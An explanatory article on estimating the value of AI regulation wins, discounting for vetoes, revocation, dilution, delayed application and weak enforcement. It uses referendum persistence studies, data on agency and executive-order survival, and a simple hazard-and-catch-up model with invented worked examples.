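# Discounting AI policy wins for reversal, dilution and weak implementation

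## What does it mean to discount a policy win?

A policy win is a policy decision that advocates sought and obtained, such as a law, an executive order, a new agency or a binding standard. Between 2023 and 2026, advocates of AI regulation obtained many, including an American presidential order, a European regulation, several US state laws, and government institutes that test advanced AI models. Charities, donors and researchers often try to estimate a win's value in money, lives or reduced risk of a disaster. The easy way is to work out how much good the rule would do each year if everyone obeyed it, and count that amount for every future year.

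The initial estimate of a policy win's value is usually too high, because a governor may veto the bill, legislators may weaken or postpone it, a later president may revoke it, or a regulator may never enforce it. Discounting the win means lowering the estimate to account for these possibilities. Economists also use "discounting" to mean counting future money or health for less than present money or health, often by 3 or 4 per cent a year. An estimate may need both adjustments. The losses discussed here come from politics and administration, and they would still apply for someone who valued benefits in 2040 as much as benefits this year.

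### From draft to changed behaviour

Dilution is the loss of expected effect between a policy's first draft and the version in force. Amendments can also strengthen a policy. When the EU's Council and Parliament revised the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, they added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The share of a draft's expected effect that survives can therefore exceed 100 per cent, so an evaluator has to compare the texts instead of assuming a loss.

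Bills can also fail without a veto. In 2026 a Utah House committee approved HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, without a dissenting vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House told the state Senate's majority leader it viewed the bill as "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Anyone who had counted the committee vote as a win would have had to reduce its value to zero.

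California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A veto is one form of reversal, the formal end of a policy. The others are repeal, revocation, a court ruling and override by a higher government. An executive order doesn't need the legislature's approval, so it is quick to obtain and easy for the next president to revoke. Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it within his first week back in office (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*).

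A law that survives all this may still require nothing of anyone for years. *The EU AI Act* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that in EU law, "entry into force" often only starts a transition period, and regulators can enforce a duty from its later date of "application". Lawmakers can postpone duties in the meantime. In July 2026, days before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (such as recruitment software) were due to apply, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

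A rule also has to be implemented. Companies need guidance or technical standards to know how to comply, and regulators need staff, powers and money. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an article in *Administration & Society*, places the start of implementation after legislators have passed the law and committed the funds. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule in force requires and what companies comply with or regulators enforce. For example, the AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but national market surveillance authorities could not enforce them until they received their powers eighteen months later, in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

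A working policy can also weaken later. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the Commerce Department adjusted its priorities at the same time, SSTI reported. Trump has since told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the institute's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither government closed its institute, so any loss would be in the work that each stopped doing.

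American state laws face a different threat called preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Five months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In Congress, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting the bill so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Pressure can also weaken a state law without preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version built on notices in May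 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

### The policy and its outcome

The last stage, when people behave differently, matters most, and no official journal records it. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024), a study of American executive orders, separates policies, which are the declarations, agreements and laws that specify what a government should do in future, from outcomes, which are what then happens. For example, a sentencing guideline is a policy, and the sentences that judges hand down are its outcome. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues that changes in how people behave solve problems, and that a policy in theory is only guidance for making those changes.

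A policy and its outcome can exist without each other. Trump ordered a barrier along the Mexican border, and miles of it still stand even though Biden paused construction in 2021. Lowande and Poznansky observe that stopping the work also meant cancelling contracts and having government lawyers change sides in land cases already under way. In Malawi, by contrast, mandatory paint standards already limited lead, but the national standards bureau had never implemented the limit because officials did not know that paint sold there contained lead.

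A policy has a date, a number and a signature, so it is easier to observe than its effects. This makes policy wins hard to score. Lowande and Poznansky argue that presidents benefit from revoking an opponent's order because it sends a signal to supporters, even if little changes in practice. Signing or revoking an order is therefore weak evidence that its effects have begun or ended.

### The estimate in words

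With the losses named, the estimate itself is short:

> Value of the win = yearly benefit at full strength × share that survived drafting × share enforced × added chance that the policy is in place that year, summed over the years, plus residual value.

Suppose a state passes an AI law whose first draft would have been worth 100 units of benefit a year with full compliance. Amendments remove some of the audits, leaving 80 per cent of the expected benefit. Companies and the regulator together deliver 70 per cent of what the final text requires.

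The added chance depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the win, including the chance that a similar policy would have come later. Suppose the law has a 90 per cent chance of still standing in its third year, and there was a 15 per cent chance the state would have had an equivalent law by then anyway. The added chance is the difference, 75 per cent, so that year is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 42 units.

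None of those losses exceeds 30 per cent, and most advocates would be content with any one of them, but together they remove 58 per cent of the value. By the tenth year, the law might have a 70 per cent chance of still being in force, and an equivalent law might have had a 40 per cent chance of arriving anyway. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the chance the win adds, and the year is worth about 17 units. All these numbers are invented, and turning evidence into such yearly chances takes a formal model.

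A delay needs no separate factor because the years before the start date add nothing to the sum. If the law that would have come anyway is only half as strong, the evaluator should subtract only half of its probability. Residual value is what a policy still contributes after its formal end, through norms, precedent, trained staff or later laws. It is added separately because the yearly sum includes nothing after repeal, and it is weighted by the probability that the policy ends.

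LEEP (2021) applies this method to lead paint in Malawi. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, had tested the main brands, found high levels of lead and taken the results to the standards bureau, which promised to start monitoring. To estimate the value of this work, the charity put the chance of the rule taking effect at 80 per cent. It assumed that compliance would be 25 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, then rise by about four points a year to 100 per cent in year 15. It also assumed that Malawi would have acted eight years later without the charity, and called the eight-year figure "a guess".

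The estimated cost was $14 per year of healthy life, with income gains converted into the same unit. If Malawi would have acted on its own only four years later, the cost rises to $21, and if twelve years later, it falls to $12. If compliance stays at 25 per cent for a second year and then climbs slowly, the cost is $17. In this model, the counterfactual therefore matters more than a slower start to compliance. Both matter much less than the share of childhood lead exposure that comes from paint, which has nothing to do with politics. LEEP assumed 20 per cent on thin evidence, and at 5 per cent the cost jumps to $48, so careful discounting can't make the estimate reliable when the undiscounted benefit is itself a guess.

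In the model, compliance only goes up, and the inputs that LEEP describes include no chance that Malawi later drops the rule or stops testing paint. Newer work has not replaced the guesses with observations. LEEP said its 2024 model of 13 country programmes was mostly predictive, because enforcement and compliance had yet to begin in most of those countries.

### Multiplying too much

The idea that losses multiply has a long history in political science. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal agency's troubled projects in Oakland, California, and concluded that it was remarkable for any federal programme to work at all. According to Contemporary Thinkers' account of their book *Implementation*, a programme must be cleared at each of several decision points, and its chance of success falls sharply as the number of points grows, even when conditions are nearly ideal.

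In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that the model's proof depended on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. It also treated each clearance as independent of the others, an assumption that an earlier critic, Elinor Bowen, had already relaxed.

Both complaints carry over to policy wins. Someone who gives every step a 90 per cent chance will estimate a 35 per cent chance of success if the policy is divided into ten steps, but 12 per cent if the same policy is divided into twenty. Assuming that the steps are independent can also distort the estimate. Suppose a law has two equally likely futures. Under a friendly government it stands and enforcement reaches 90 per cent. Under a hostile government it is repealed, and enforcement would have been only 10 per cent had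 it survived. An evaluator who multiplies the average enforcement of 50 per cent by the 50 per cent chance of survival gets 25 per cent. The correct figure is 45 per cent, because enforcement is 90 per cent in the only future where the law survives. The share enforced should always be estimated on the condition that the rule still stands.

A simpler kind of double counting happens when an expert's estimate already allows for weak enforcement. Suppose an evaluator asks an expert how much a reporting law would reduce the risk of a serious incident. She thinks it would be worth 10 units a year with full compliance, but she expects weak enforcement and answers 6 without mentioning the adjustment. The evaluator then applies a 60 per cent enforcement share and records 3.6, which discounts for weak enforcement twice. The evaluator can avoid this by asking her what she assumed.

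The same mistake can happen with dilution. If the benefit figure refers to the law as enacted, it already reflects the amendments, so the share that survived drafting should be 100 per cent. The counterfactual can also be counted twice. Some estimates of how long policies last compare places that narrowly adopted a policy with places that narrowly rejected it. The difference between them is already the added chance, so the counterfactual doesn't need to be subtracted again.

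### Harmful policies

The estimate works whether or not the policy is good, so people who disagree about the merits of Colorado's 2024 act could still agree on how likely it was to last. If the invented AI law did 100 units of harm a year at full strength, its expected harm in the third year would be 42 units, and opponents who campaign for repeal should expect to gain about that much from that year. Reversal, dilution and lax enforcement would then all be gains. Trump's order against state AI laws is a policy win for those who wanted fewer state rules, and it is exposed to the same losses, since a later president can revoke it and judges can reject the task force's arguments.

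It is safer to discount a rule's benefits and costs separately, because they may not shrink at the same rate. If a company hires compliance staff for a duty that legislators then postpone, it has already spent the money, but the public is still waiting for the protection. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, for a net value of 40. If half the benefits and four fifths of the costs arrive, the net value is 50 − 48 = 2. Applying a single percentage discount to the net value would hide this. LEEP adjusted the two separately in Malawi. It scaled the benefits by compliance, counted the government's costs only for the eight years by which it thought it had brought enforcement forward, and halved those costs because it expected the money would otherwise have gone to less cost-effective uses.

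## How long do laws, programmes and executive orders usually last?

For each future year, the estimate needs the probability that the policy is still in place and the probability that a similar one would have arrived without the win. Researchers have measured one or both for older, mostly American policies, and the results vary greatly by type of policy. Most ballot measures that voters narrowly approved were still in operation decades later, but most federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. The AI rules adopted since 2023 are too recent for a record that long.

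### Laws that voters narrowly passed or rejected

The longest record comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced the legal history of more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. He wanted to know how much the vote itself affected whether a policy was in force decades later.

To estimate how much passing a referendum affects whether a policy is in force decades later, Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. His cut-off was the share of votes needed to pass, typically 50 per cent, and he kept only referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of it. A measure with 50.4 per cent support and one with 49.6 per cent were about equally popular, and bad weather on polling day could have swapped their results. If many more of the narrow winners are in force forty years later, the likely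 cause is that they won. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would overstate the effect of passing, because popular policies are more likely to pass and are probably also harder to repeal and quicker to return after a defeat.

After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in place, against just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Passing also raised the share in place by over 40 percentage points after 20 years and after 40 years, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. The result held across a wide range of topics and political contexts, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS profile of his dissertation.

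After a century, about 20 of every 100 policies that narrowly passed were no longer in place, while about 40 of every 100 that narrowly failed were in place despite the defeat. The chance that a policy would have been adopted anyway therefore reduces the value of a win about twice as much as repeal does. An advocate who considered only repeal would multiply the value of the win by 80 per cent, when the right figure is about 40 per cent.

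Most of the narrowly defeated policies that later passed did so within the first few years or decades, after which the share in force levelled off. The amount by which an initial win raises a policy's chance of being in force therefore falls early and then changes slowly. Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average. Charities had typically assumed about five, and LEEP guessed eight for lead paint in Malawi.

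Some readers objected that Freitas-Groff's estimates of how long policies last can't be compared directly with the periods charities use. A charity may pick a short period as a crude allowance for benefits that shrink each year, because the problem changes or another policy achieves part of the same benefit. Replacing five years with a hundred while keeping the yearly benefit fixed would then overstate the value. Freitas-Groff accepted part of this. He was open to using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 his results might suggest, but still thought five to ten was an order of magnitude too short. He also counted a policy as in place if some version of it was operating, so a close substitute would count but a looser one might not.

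The 40-point figure measures only the effect of turning a narrow loss into a narrow win for an existing referendum. Supporters of a defeated measure can try again, and their later successes partly explain why so many narrowly defeated measures end up in force. Someone who proposes a policy that nobody else would have pursued gets more credit. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 points, using a method that assumes a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones. An evaluator therefore has to find out who else was working on the same bill. If several groups were, the 40-point figure is the better guide, and it may even be too high.

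Persistence varied little between policies. Neither Freitas-Groff's own ratings of a policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost to the state predicted how long the effect lasted, and results were similar for left-leaning and right-leaning policies. Persistence was slightly lower for policies that affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election. He argued that policies persist because interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then fades, so few people try to reopen the question. He found little sign that voters came to like a policy because it existed.

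Policies that allow for bargaining also persisted less. Freitas-Groff looked at Congress case by case and found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and the pattern for taxes was similar. If a weaker law would have passed anyway, passing the stronger one achieves less. His results for congressional legislation and referendums abroad were otherwise close to those for American states, but the samples were much smaller and covered fewer years.

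Close votes are also a special case, since many laws pass comfortably. In a simulation in a later version of the paper, the effect of passing after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with over 55 per cent support, because policies that popular are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. That would lower a 40-point effect to about 30 points. Real data from states that require more than a simple majority gave similar results to the main sample, but the estimates were very noisy.

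*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same design to local votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a referendum barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average than those where one barely passed, and passed about 0.28 more. If each extra victory achieved as much as the failed proposal would have, about 28 per cent of the value of a narrow win would have come even if the vote had failed.

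The 28 per cent is lower than the 40 per cent in the state data, but Freitas-Groff followed individual policies, whereas Gill and colleagues counted later votes in the same place. A town can hold several land votes that protect different amounts of land. Gill and colleagues found no sign that advocates systematically revised a proposal after losing, although voters seemed to respond well to revisions. Advocates who do revise might therefore reverse more than 28 per cent of their defeats.

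### Federal programmes and agencies

Ballot measures are a small part of government, and a yes-or-no question is simpler than a programme with a budget. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed 2,059 federal programmes between 1971 and 2003. Lowande and Poznansky list that study among several that connect a law's lifespan to the parties in power when Congress passed it and afterwards. AI laws are often both complex and divisive. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan argued that Congress is more likely to change complex laws, because legislators are unsure of the effects when they vote, and that a divisive law gives future majorities more reason to reopen it.

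The standard view was once that government agencies almost never close. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had only included agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not have appeared in the data, so the sample was biased towards agencies that last.

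Lewis instead took the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the US Government Manual, an official directory that lists defunct agencies in an appendix. Before the last day of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended, which is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62. Lewis had 6,550 observations, one for each year that each agency existed, so the average risk of ending was about 3.8 per cent a year. Congress or a president had always meant some of the agencies to be temporary, which raises that average.

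The figure also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if the staff and some of the work survived, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions the same year. Each counts as one termination, although the public lost much more in the second case.

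Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination. Opponents who lost the fight over an agency's creation get another chance when they next hold power. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the effects of new technology, is a case close to AI policy. Congress created it in 1972 and eliminated it in 1995, after Republicans won a majority. The party's leaders described this as a budget saving, but many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into areas they thought lay outside its charter, such as health care.

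An average of 3.8 per cent does not show how the risk changes as an agency ages. The political scientist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because it builds ties with the groups it serves. If so, the risk is highest at the start and then falls. Other scholars argued that legislators protect an agency carefully when they create it, which would make it safest in its first years and more exposed as the original coalition breaks up.

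*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested these ideas with a formal model and data on agencies created after 1946. In the model, a politician does not know whether a new agency is competent and loyal. She learns mostly from rare bad news, such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Closing the agency is costly and hard to undo, so she waits until she has learned enough to justify it. The model therefore predicts that few agencies will end in their first years, and that the risk of closure will rise as evidence comes in and later fall.

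In line with this pattern, an agency's risk of termination over its first 50 years was highest about five years after its creation. Agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high or when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. The deficit finding is surprising because politicians usually justify closures as savings. However, closing an agency often costs money in the short run.

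If a new institute survives its first two years, an evaluator has learned little about its later chances, because the most dangerous years are still to come. Applying a single average rate from the first day would overstate the risk in the early years and understate it in the middle ones.

### Executive orders

The most comprehensive earlier study of how presidents revoke executive orders, by Sharece Thrower (2017), covered orders from 1937 to 2013. She found strong evidence that presidents revoke orders when they disagree with the president who signed them. Lowande and Poznansky repeated her work and extended it to nearly 6,500 orders signed up to 18 January 2021.

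About 75 per cent of these orders have never been revoked. This does not mean that an order has a 75 per cent chance of continuing to work, because the figure counts only formal status and mixes orders of very different ages. An order from 2020 had had little time to be revoked, while an old order may remain on the books because it did its job long ago and nobody needed to remove it.

The count of revocations probably overstates the risk of hostile reversal. A mass revocation in 1986 removed many old orders, and without it the number of active orders would have risen throughout the period. More than half of all revocations came from a president of the same party as the signer, and about 29 per cent came from the signer himself. Many of these were probably updates or housekeeping, so an evaluator estimating the risk of hostile reversal should not count them as defeats.

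To get closer to political reversals, Lowande and Poznansky measured how often a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. This covers roughly the first one to seven years of an order's life, depending on when in the preceding term the president signed it. They left out ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices on holidays. The baseline chance of revocation was 11 per cent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had controlled Congress at the time of signing.

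The contents of the order mattered more than either. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders whose results are hard to undo from the rest. The first group covers orders that release, move, alter or set aside government property or staff, such as a sale of land or a military deployment. For example, a 1940 order set aside land in Nevada for target practice. Bombing left it good for little else, and the government later tested nuclear weapons there. The second group covers orders that create a commission, request recommendations or set rules for future decisions.

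Presidents had revoked 21 per cent of the hard-to-undo orders and 30 per cent of the others. With controls for political conditions, presidents were 6.6 percentage points less likely to revoke a hard-to-undo order during the next term. A change of party also seemed to matter less for these orders, but the difference between the groups was too uncertain to be sure.

The classification is rough. The coders sorted 63 per cent of the orders by text matching, without anyone reading them. They also judged each order by what it was meant to do and assumed that officials had carried it out, so an order classed as hard to undo may have done very little.

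### What changes when the policy is about AI

Executive orders that directly affect government assets or staff tend to last longer, but they have become less common. They made up more than half of all orders until the early 1950s and have made up about one in five since Ronald Reagan's presidency. An AI order that asks agencies for reports, guidance or new procedures is easier to revoke, whatever its subject. An order that buys computing equipment for public researchers or moves staff into a testing team would be more like the durable ones.

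Averages can be misleading for an order as prominent as Joe Biden's 2023 AI order. Adding the full 4.5 points for a successor from the other party and the full 6.6 points for an order whose results are easy to undo raises the 11 per cent baseline to about 22 per cent. That probably overstates what the averages imply, since the baseline already includes many orders of both kinds. Trump's quick revocation is consistent with a 22 per cent chance, but the average order in the sample dealt with a much less prominent subject.

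A better comparison may be the small set of directives that have become marks of party identity. Ronald Reagan barred American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and the policy changed at each of the next five handovers between parties. Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Barack Obama reversed it again, Trump brought it back in an expanded form and Biden ended it. A directive like that is likely to last until the next election but has almost no chance of surviving a change of party. Whether an AI order belongs in this group depends on how partisan the issue has become by the time the next president takes office, which the evaluator has to judge separately.

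The referendum results are the most useful starting point for AI statutes, but several features of AI laws lower their expected persistence. Freitas-Groff explains the persistence of referendum results by attention fading after the vote. Attention to AI has not faded, and disputes over state AI laws since 2025 have drawn in the Senate, the White House and the Justice Department. Continued attention gives opponents more chances to reopen a law and advocates of a defeated bill more chances to pass it. Both reduce the difference that the original win made.

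AI laws also have many parts that legislators can adjust, such as the size of model a rule covers or the date a duty begins, whereas a yes-or-no referendum question leaves less to adjust. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law, and a researcher who counts any version of a policy as still in place might record the original as having survived. Persistence rates of this kind give little information about dilution, so an evaluator who uses them for AI has to allow for later weakening as well.

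A rule's subject can also change before the rule does. Freitas-Groff thought that policies last so long that technical obsolescence may limit their effect more than politics does. That applies strongly to AI. A safety duty written around the models of 2025 might still be in force in 2060 but have no effect. Evidence on survival after 100 years is of little use for a rule that may matter most in the next five or ten. The early part of each survival curve matters more, and the differences there are large. Most narrow ballot winners stay in place, but agencies are approaching the year when they are most likely to be terminated.

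The closest available comparison may be with other rules for digital technology, though the evidence is thin. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, reports that courts struck down India's official fact-checking unit and that a Mongolian criminal provision on false information was also invalidated. Australia's government withdrew its misinformation bill after sustained opposition, but Singapore's law against online falsehoods has remained in force. Rules that require labels showing where content came from, which apply to much AI-generated material, are too new for firm conclusions about how long they last.

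For a state AI law that passed narrowly, then, an added chance of 40 points after 20 years looks optimistic. How much lower it should be is a matter of judgement, since no study has measured the combined effect of salience and bargaining on a law of this kind. For an institute, the agency data suggest a risk of a few per cent a year that rises towards the fifth year. But AI testing institutes are close to the research institutions that Lewis excluded from his sample. He also did not count a new name alone as an ending, so an institute could lose much of its work and still appear in the statistics as surviving.

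## How can the chance of reversal be turned into a number?

A simple model needs only two rates. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a government or court ends a policy that is still in place. The catch-up rate, c, is the chance per year that a place without the policy adopts an equivalent one. Together they determine how quickly the advantage of winning wears off.

Imagine two copies of a state, one where the governor signs an AI safety bill today and one where she vetoes it. Let W be the probability that the first copy has the law t years from now, and L the probability that the second does. If a state with the law reverses it at a yearly rate h, and a state without it adopts a similar one at a yearly rate c, then W changes at the rate −hW + c(1 − W) and L at the rate −hL + c(1 − L). Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels the constant c, so the gap W − L shrinks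 at the rate (h + c)(W − L).

A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. The gap starts at 1, because on the first day one copy has the law and the other does not:

> Advantage after t years = e^(−(h + c)t)

The rates add up because the advantage can end in two ways: the first copy can lose the law, or the second copy can get one. Summing the advantage over every moment up to a horizon of T years gives the counterfactual years gained, meaning the extra years of policy that exist because of the win:

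> Counterfactual years = (1 − e^(−(h + c)T)) / (h + c)

However long the horizon, the result can never exceed 1/(h + c).

The formula treats reversal as a constant risk at every moment, so an annual rate of 10 per cent means a chance of about 9.5 per cent over a year. An evaluator who starts with a yearly probability p can convert it to a rate h with h = −ln(1 − p). The two are nearly equal when p is small.

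### A ten-year example

Suppose a state AI law has a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year and a catch-up rate, c, of 8 per cent a year, and its effects are counted over ten years. Both rates are invented, but c is easy to estimate from how often supporters try again and how often they succeed. Gill and colleagues found that towns' second attempts at a land referendum succeeded about half the time. If supporters of a vetoed AI bill try again roughly once every six years and succeed equally often, c is about 8 per cent.

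After five years, the state that won has a 67 per cent chance of having the law, against 26 per cent for the state that lost. After ten years the figures are 54 and 37 per cent. Over the decade, the win adds about 4.6 counterfactual years. Allowing for repeal but not for the chance that the losing state later passes the law would give 6.3.

If the law's duties start a year after signing, the total falls from 4.6 years to 3.7. The delay removes one of the ten years but a fifth of the value, because the losing state is least likely to have caught up in the first year. This assumes that a later law in the losing state would take effect immediately. If that law also had a one-year wait, the win would be worth 4.0 years.

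If amendments leave 70 per cent of the law's expected effect, the 3.7 years fall to 2.6. If the regulator then enforces half of what remains, they fall to 1.3, compared with the ten years a naive estimate would have given.

The table shows what happens to the 1.3 effective years when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
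|---|---|---|---|
| Share enforced | 50% | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Share surviving drafting | 70% | 0.65 | 1.9 (at the 100% maximum) |
| Hazard rate | 10% | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Catch-up rate | 8% | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Delay | 1 year | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Horizon | 10 years | 0.83 | 1.6 |

Enforcement and drafting matter most here because the result is proportional to each. Changes in the hazard rate have a smaller effect because the catch-up rate applies even when there is no risk of repeal. With the other inputs unchanged, a law that nobody could repeal would yield about 2.1 effective years, less than an ordinary law with full enforcement.

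That ranking depends on how uncertain each input is. An evaluator might be sure that enforcement will fall between 40 and 60 per cent but have little idea whether the hazard rate is 0.5 or 40 per cent. The result falls from 2.0 to 0.4 effective years over that range of hazard rates, so the hazard rate would deserve more research. The hazard rate also matters more over longer horizons, because a small yearly risk has more time to build up.

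### When the risk is not steady

If the rates change from year to year, the evaluator can use the same formula but replace (h + c)t with the sum of h + c over the years so far. This allows for several causes of reversal and for elections.

A state AI law might face a yearly rate of 4 per cent for repeal by the legislature, 3 per cent for a court striking it down and 3 per cent for preemption by Congress. If the risks are independent, these rates add up to 10 per cent. The ten-year probabilities don't add up in the same way. Taken alone, they are 33, 26 and 26 per cent, which sum to 85, but the chance that at least one of the three causes ends the law is 63 per cent, because Congress would preempt some laws that the legislature was going to repeal anyway. Eliminating the risk of preemption would therefore raise the counterfactual years only from 4.6 to 5.2.

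Elections concentrate the risk around a few dates. One way to model this is to cut the ordinary hazard rate to 2 per cent and add a one-in-three chance of reversal each time a new governor takes office. That one-in-three chance could represent an even chance that an opponent of the law wins and a two-in-three chance that the opponent then gets rid of it. If handovers come in years three and seven, the law is about as likely to survive the decade as it was with a steady 10 per cent rate, and the win yields 4.8 years instead of 4.6.

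The date of signing makes a bigger difference. If a law is signed just after a handover, the next ones come in years four and eight, and the law yields 5.1 counterfactual years. The same law signed a year before a handover yields 3.9, because three handovers fall within the decade. An average reversal rate is good enough for a rough ten-year estimate, but it would miss most of the risk to an executive order signed in a president's last year.

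Averages also mislead when some policies are much more fragile than others. If half of a group of laws have an annual hazard rate of 18 per cent and the other half have a rate of 2 per cent, the average in the first year is 10 per cent. The fragile laws disappear faster, so by the tenth year the average among the surviving laws is under 5 per cent, even though no individual law has become safer. An analyst who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that laws become more secure as they age.

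The mix raises the ten-year total only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.9 counterfactual years, but it changes long-range forecasts a great deal, as Freitas-Groff's referendum data show. The gap of roughly 40 points between narrow winners and narrow losers after 20 years implies a combined rate, h + c, of 4.6 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, the gap after a century would have been one point, but it was still about 40. The same calculation over the whole century gives a combined rate of 0.9 per cent a year. The 4.6 per cent rate is the better guide to the next ten years of an AI law, but it may be too low for the first few, because defeated campaigners often try again quickly.

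### Surviving an election

Surviving an election is evidence that a law is durable only if the law was in danger of repeal. In the earlier example, half of laws are fragile and half are durable. Opponents who take power repeal a fragile law 80 per cent of the time and a durable one 10 per cent of the time. Before any election, the chance that the next hostile government repeals a given law is the average of the two rates, 45 per cent.

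If a hostile government wins and serves a full term, about 55 of 100 such laws would survive, 45 of them durable and 10 fragile. A law that survives therefore has an 82 per cent chance of being durable, up from 50 per cent, and the chance that the next hostile government repeals it falls from 45 to about 23 per cent.

If the law's supporters had won the election instead, the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about how durable the law is. The chance of repeal by a future hostile government would still be 45 per cent. The law would be more likely to survive to the end of the decade, because one risky election would have passed, but the hazard rate at the next handover should stay the same. An evaluator who lowers that rate after every election, whoever wins, will become overconfident in laws that have only been in force under supportive governments.

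### Many wins, one election

The same election can threaten every policy that a party opposes. Suppose a funder supported three similar laws, any one of which would achieve its goal, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reversal after the next election. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 2.7 per cent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that a hostile government takes power, and that only this government would reverse the laws, each independently with a probability of 60 per cent. Each law still has a 30 per cent chance of reversal, but the chance of losing all three is 10.8 per cent.

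The expected number of laws lost is 0.9 in both cases, so shared risk makes no difference to an estimate that adds up the value of each win. It matters when the wins are backups for each other, because the second and third laws then add less protection than they would if the risks were independent.

Climate funders have already had this problem. According to *This Moment in Climate Action*, the mainstream climate community invested almost exclusively in coalitions and strategies suited to favourable conditions that no longer exist, and also provoked a backlash. This judgement was made with hindsight and does not show that a more varied set of grants would have done better.

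Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* lists diversification with negative correlations as a response, which means funding some bets that do well when others fail. State and federal AI rules could work this way if a hostile White House made state legislatures more eager to act, but not if it also persuaded Congress to preempt the states. Wins in different countries share less of this risk, although the same lobbying or trade pressure can still affect them.

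### Speed-up assumptions

Many funders skip the two rates and assume a speed-up, meaning the policy would have come anyway some number of years later. The advantage stays at 100 per cent for those years and then drops to zero. This method assumes the policy is permanent once adopted, unless the funder has shortened the period to allow for repeal.

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) shows how much an estimate can depend on the number of years chosen. The large philanthropic funder assumes that its research grants speed up technologies others would eventually have developed. For a trial of a cholesterol drug as a tuberculosis treatment, it first assumed a speed-up of one year. It later thought three was closer, because few other funders were available and it had backed the lead researcher early. It also cut the chance of success from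 40 to 30 per cent and changed its estimate of when the drug would be widely used from 8 years away to 18. If cases fall 2 per cent a year, as it assumes, the three changes together would multiply the expected value by about 1.8, because the longer speed-up outweighs the other two.

Treating a win as a speed-up suits a drug better than a law, because a new government can repeal the law. Open Philanthropy also assumed an eight-year speed-up for a handheld test for lead in paint, whose benefits depend on regulators. It gave the development work only 10 per cent of the credit, since others would have to adopt and enforce the method. For companies' promises to treat chickens better, it usually applies an adjustment of 40 to 60 per cent for the later work of getting companies to keep those promises.

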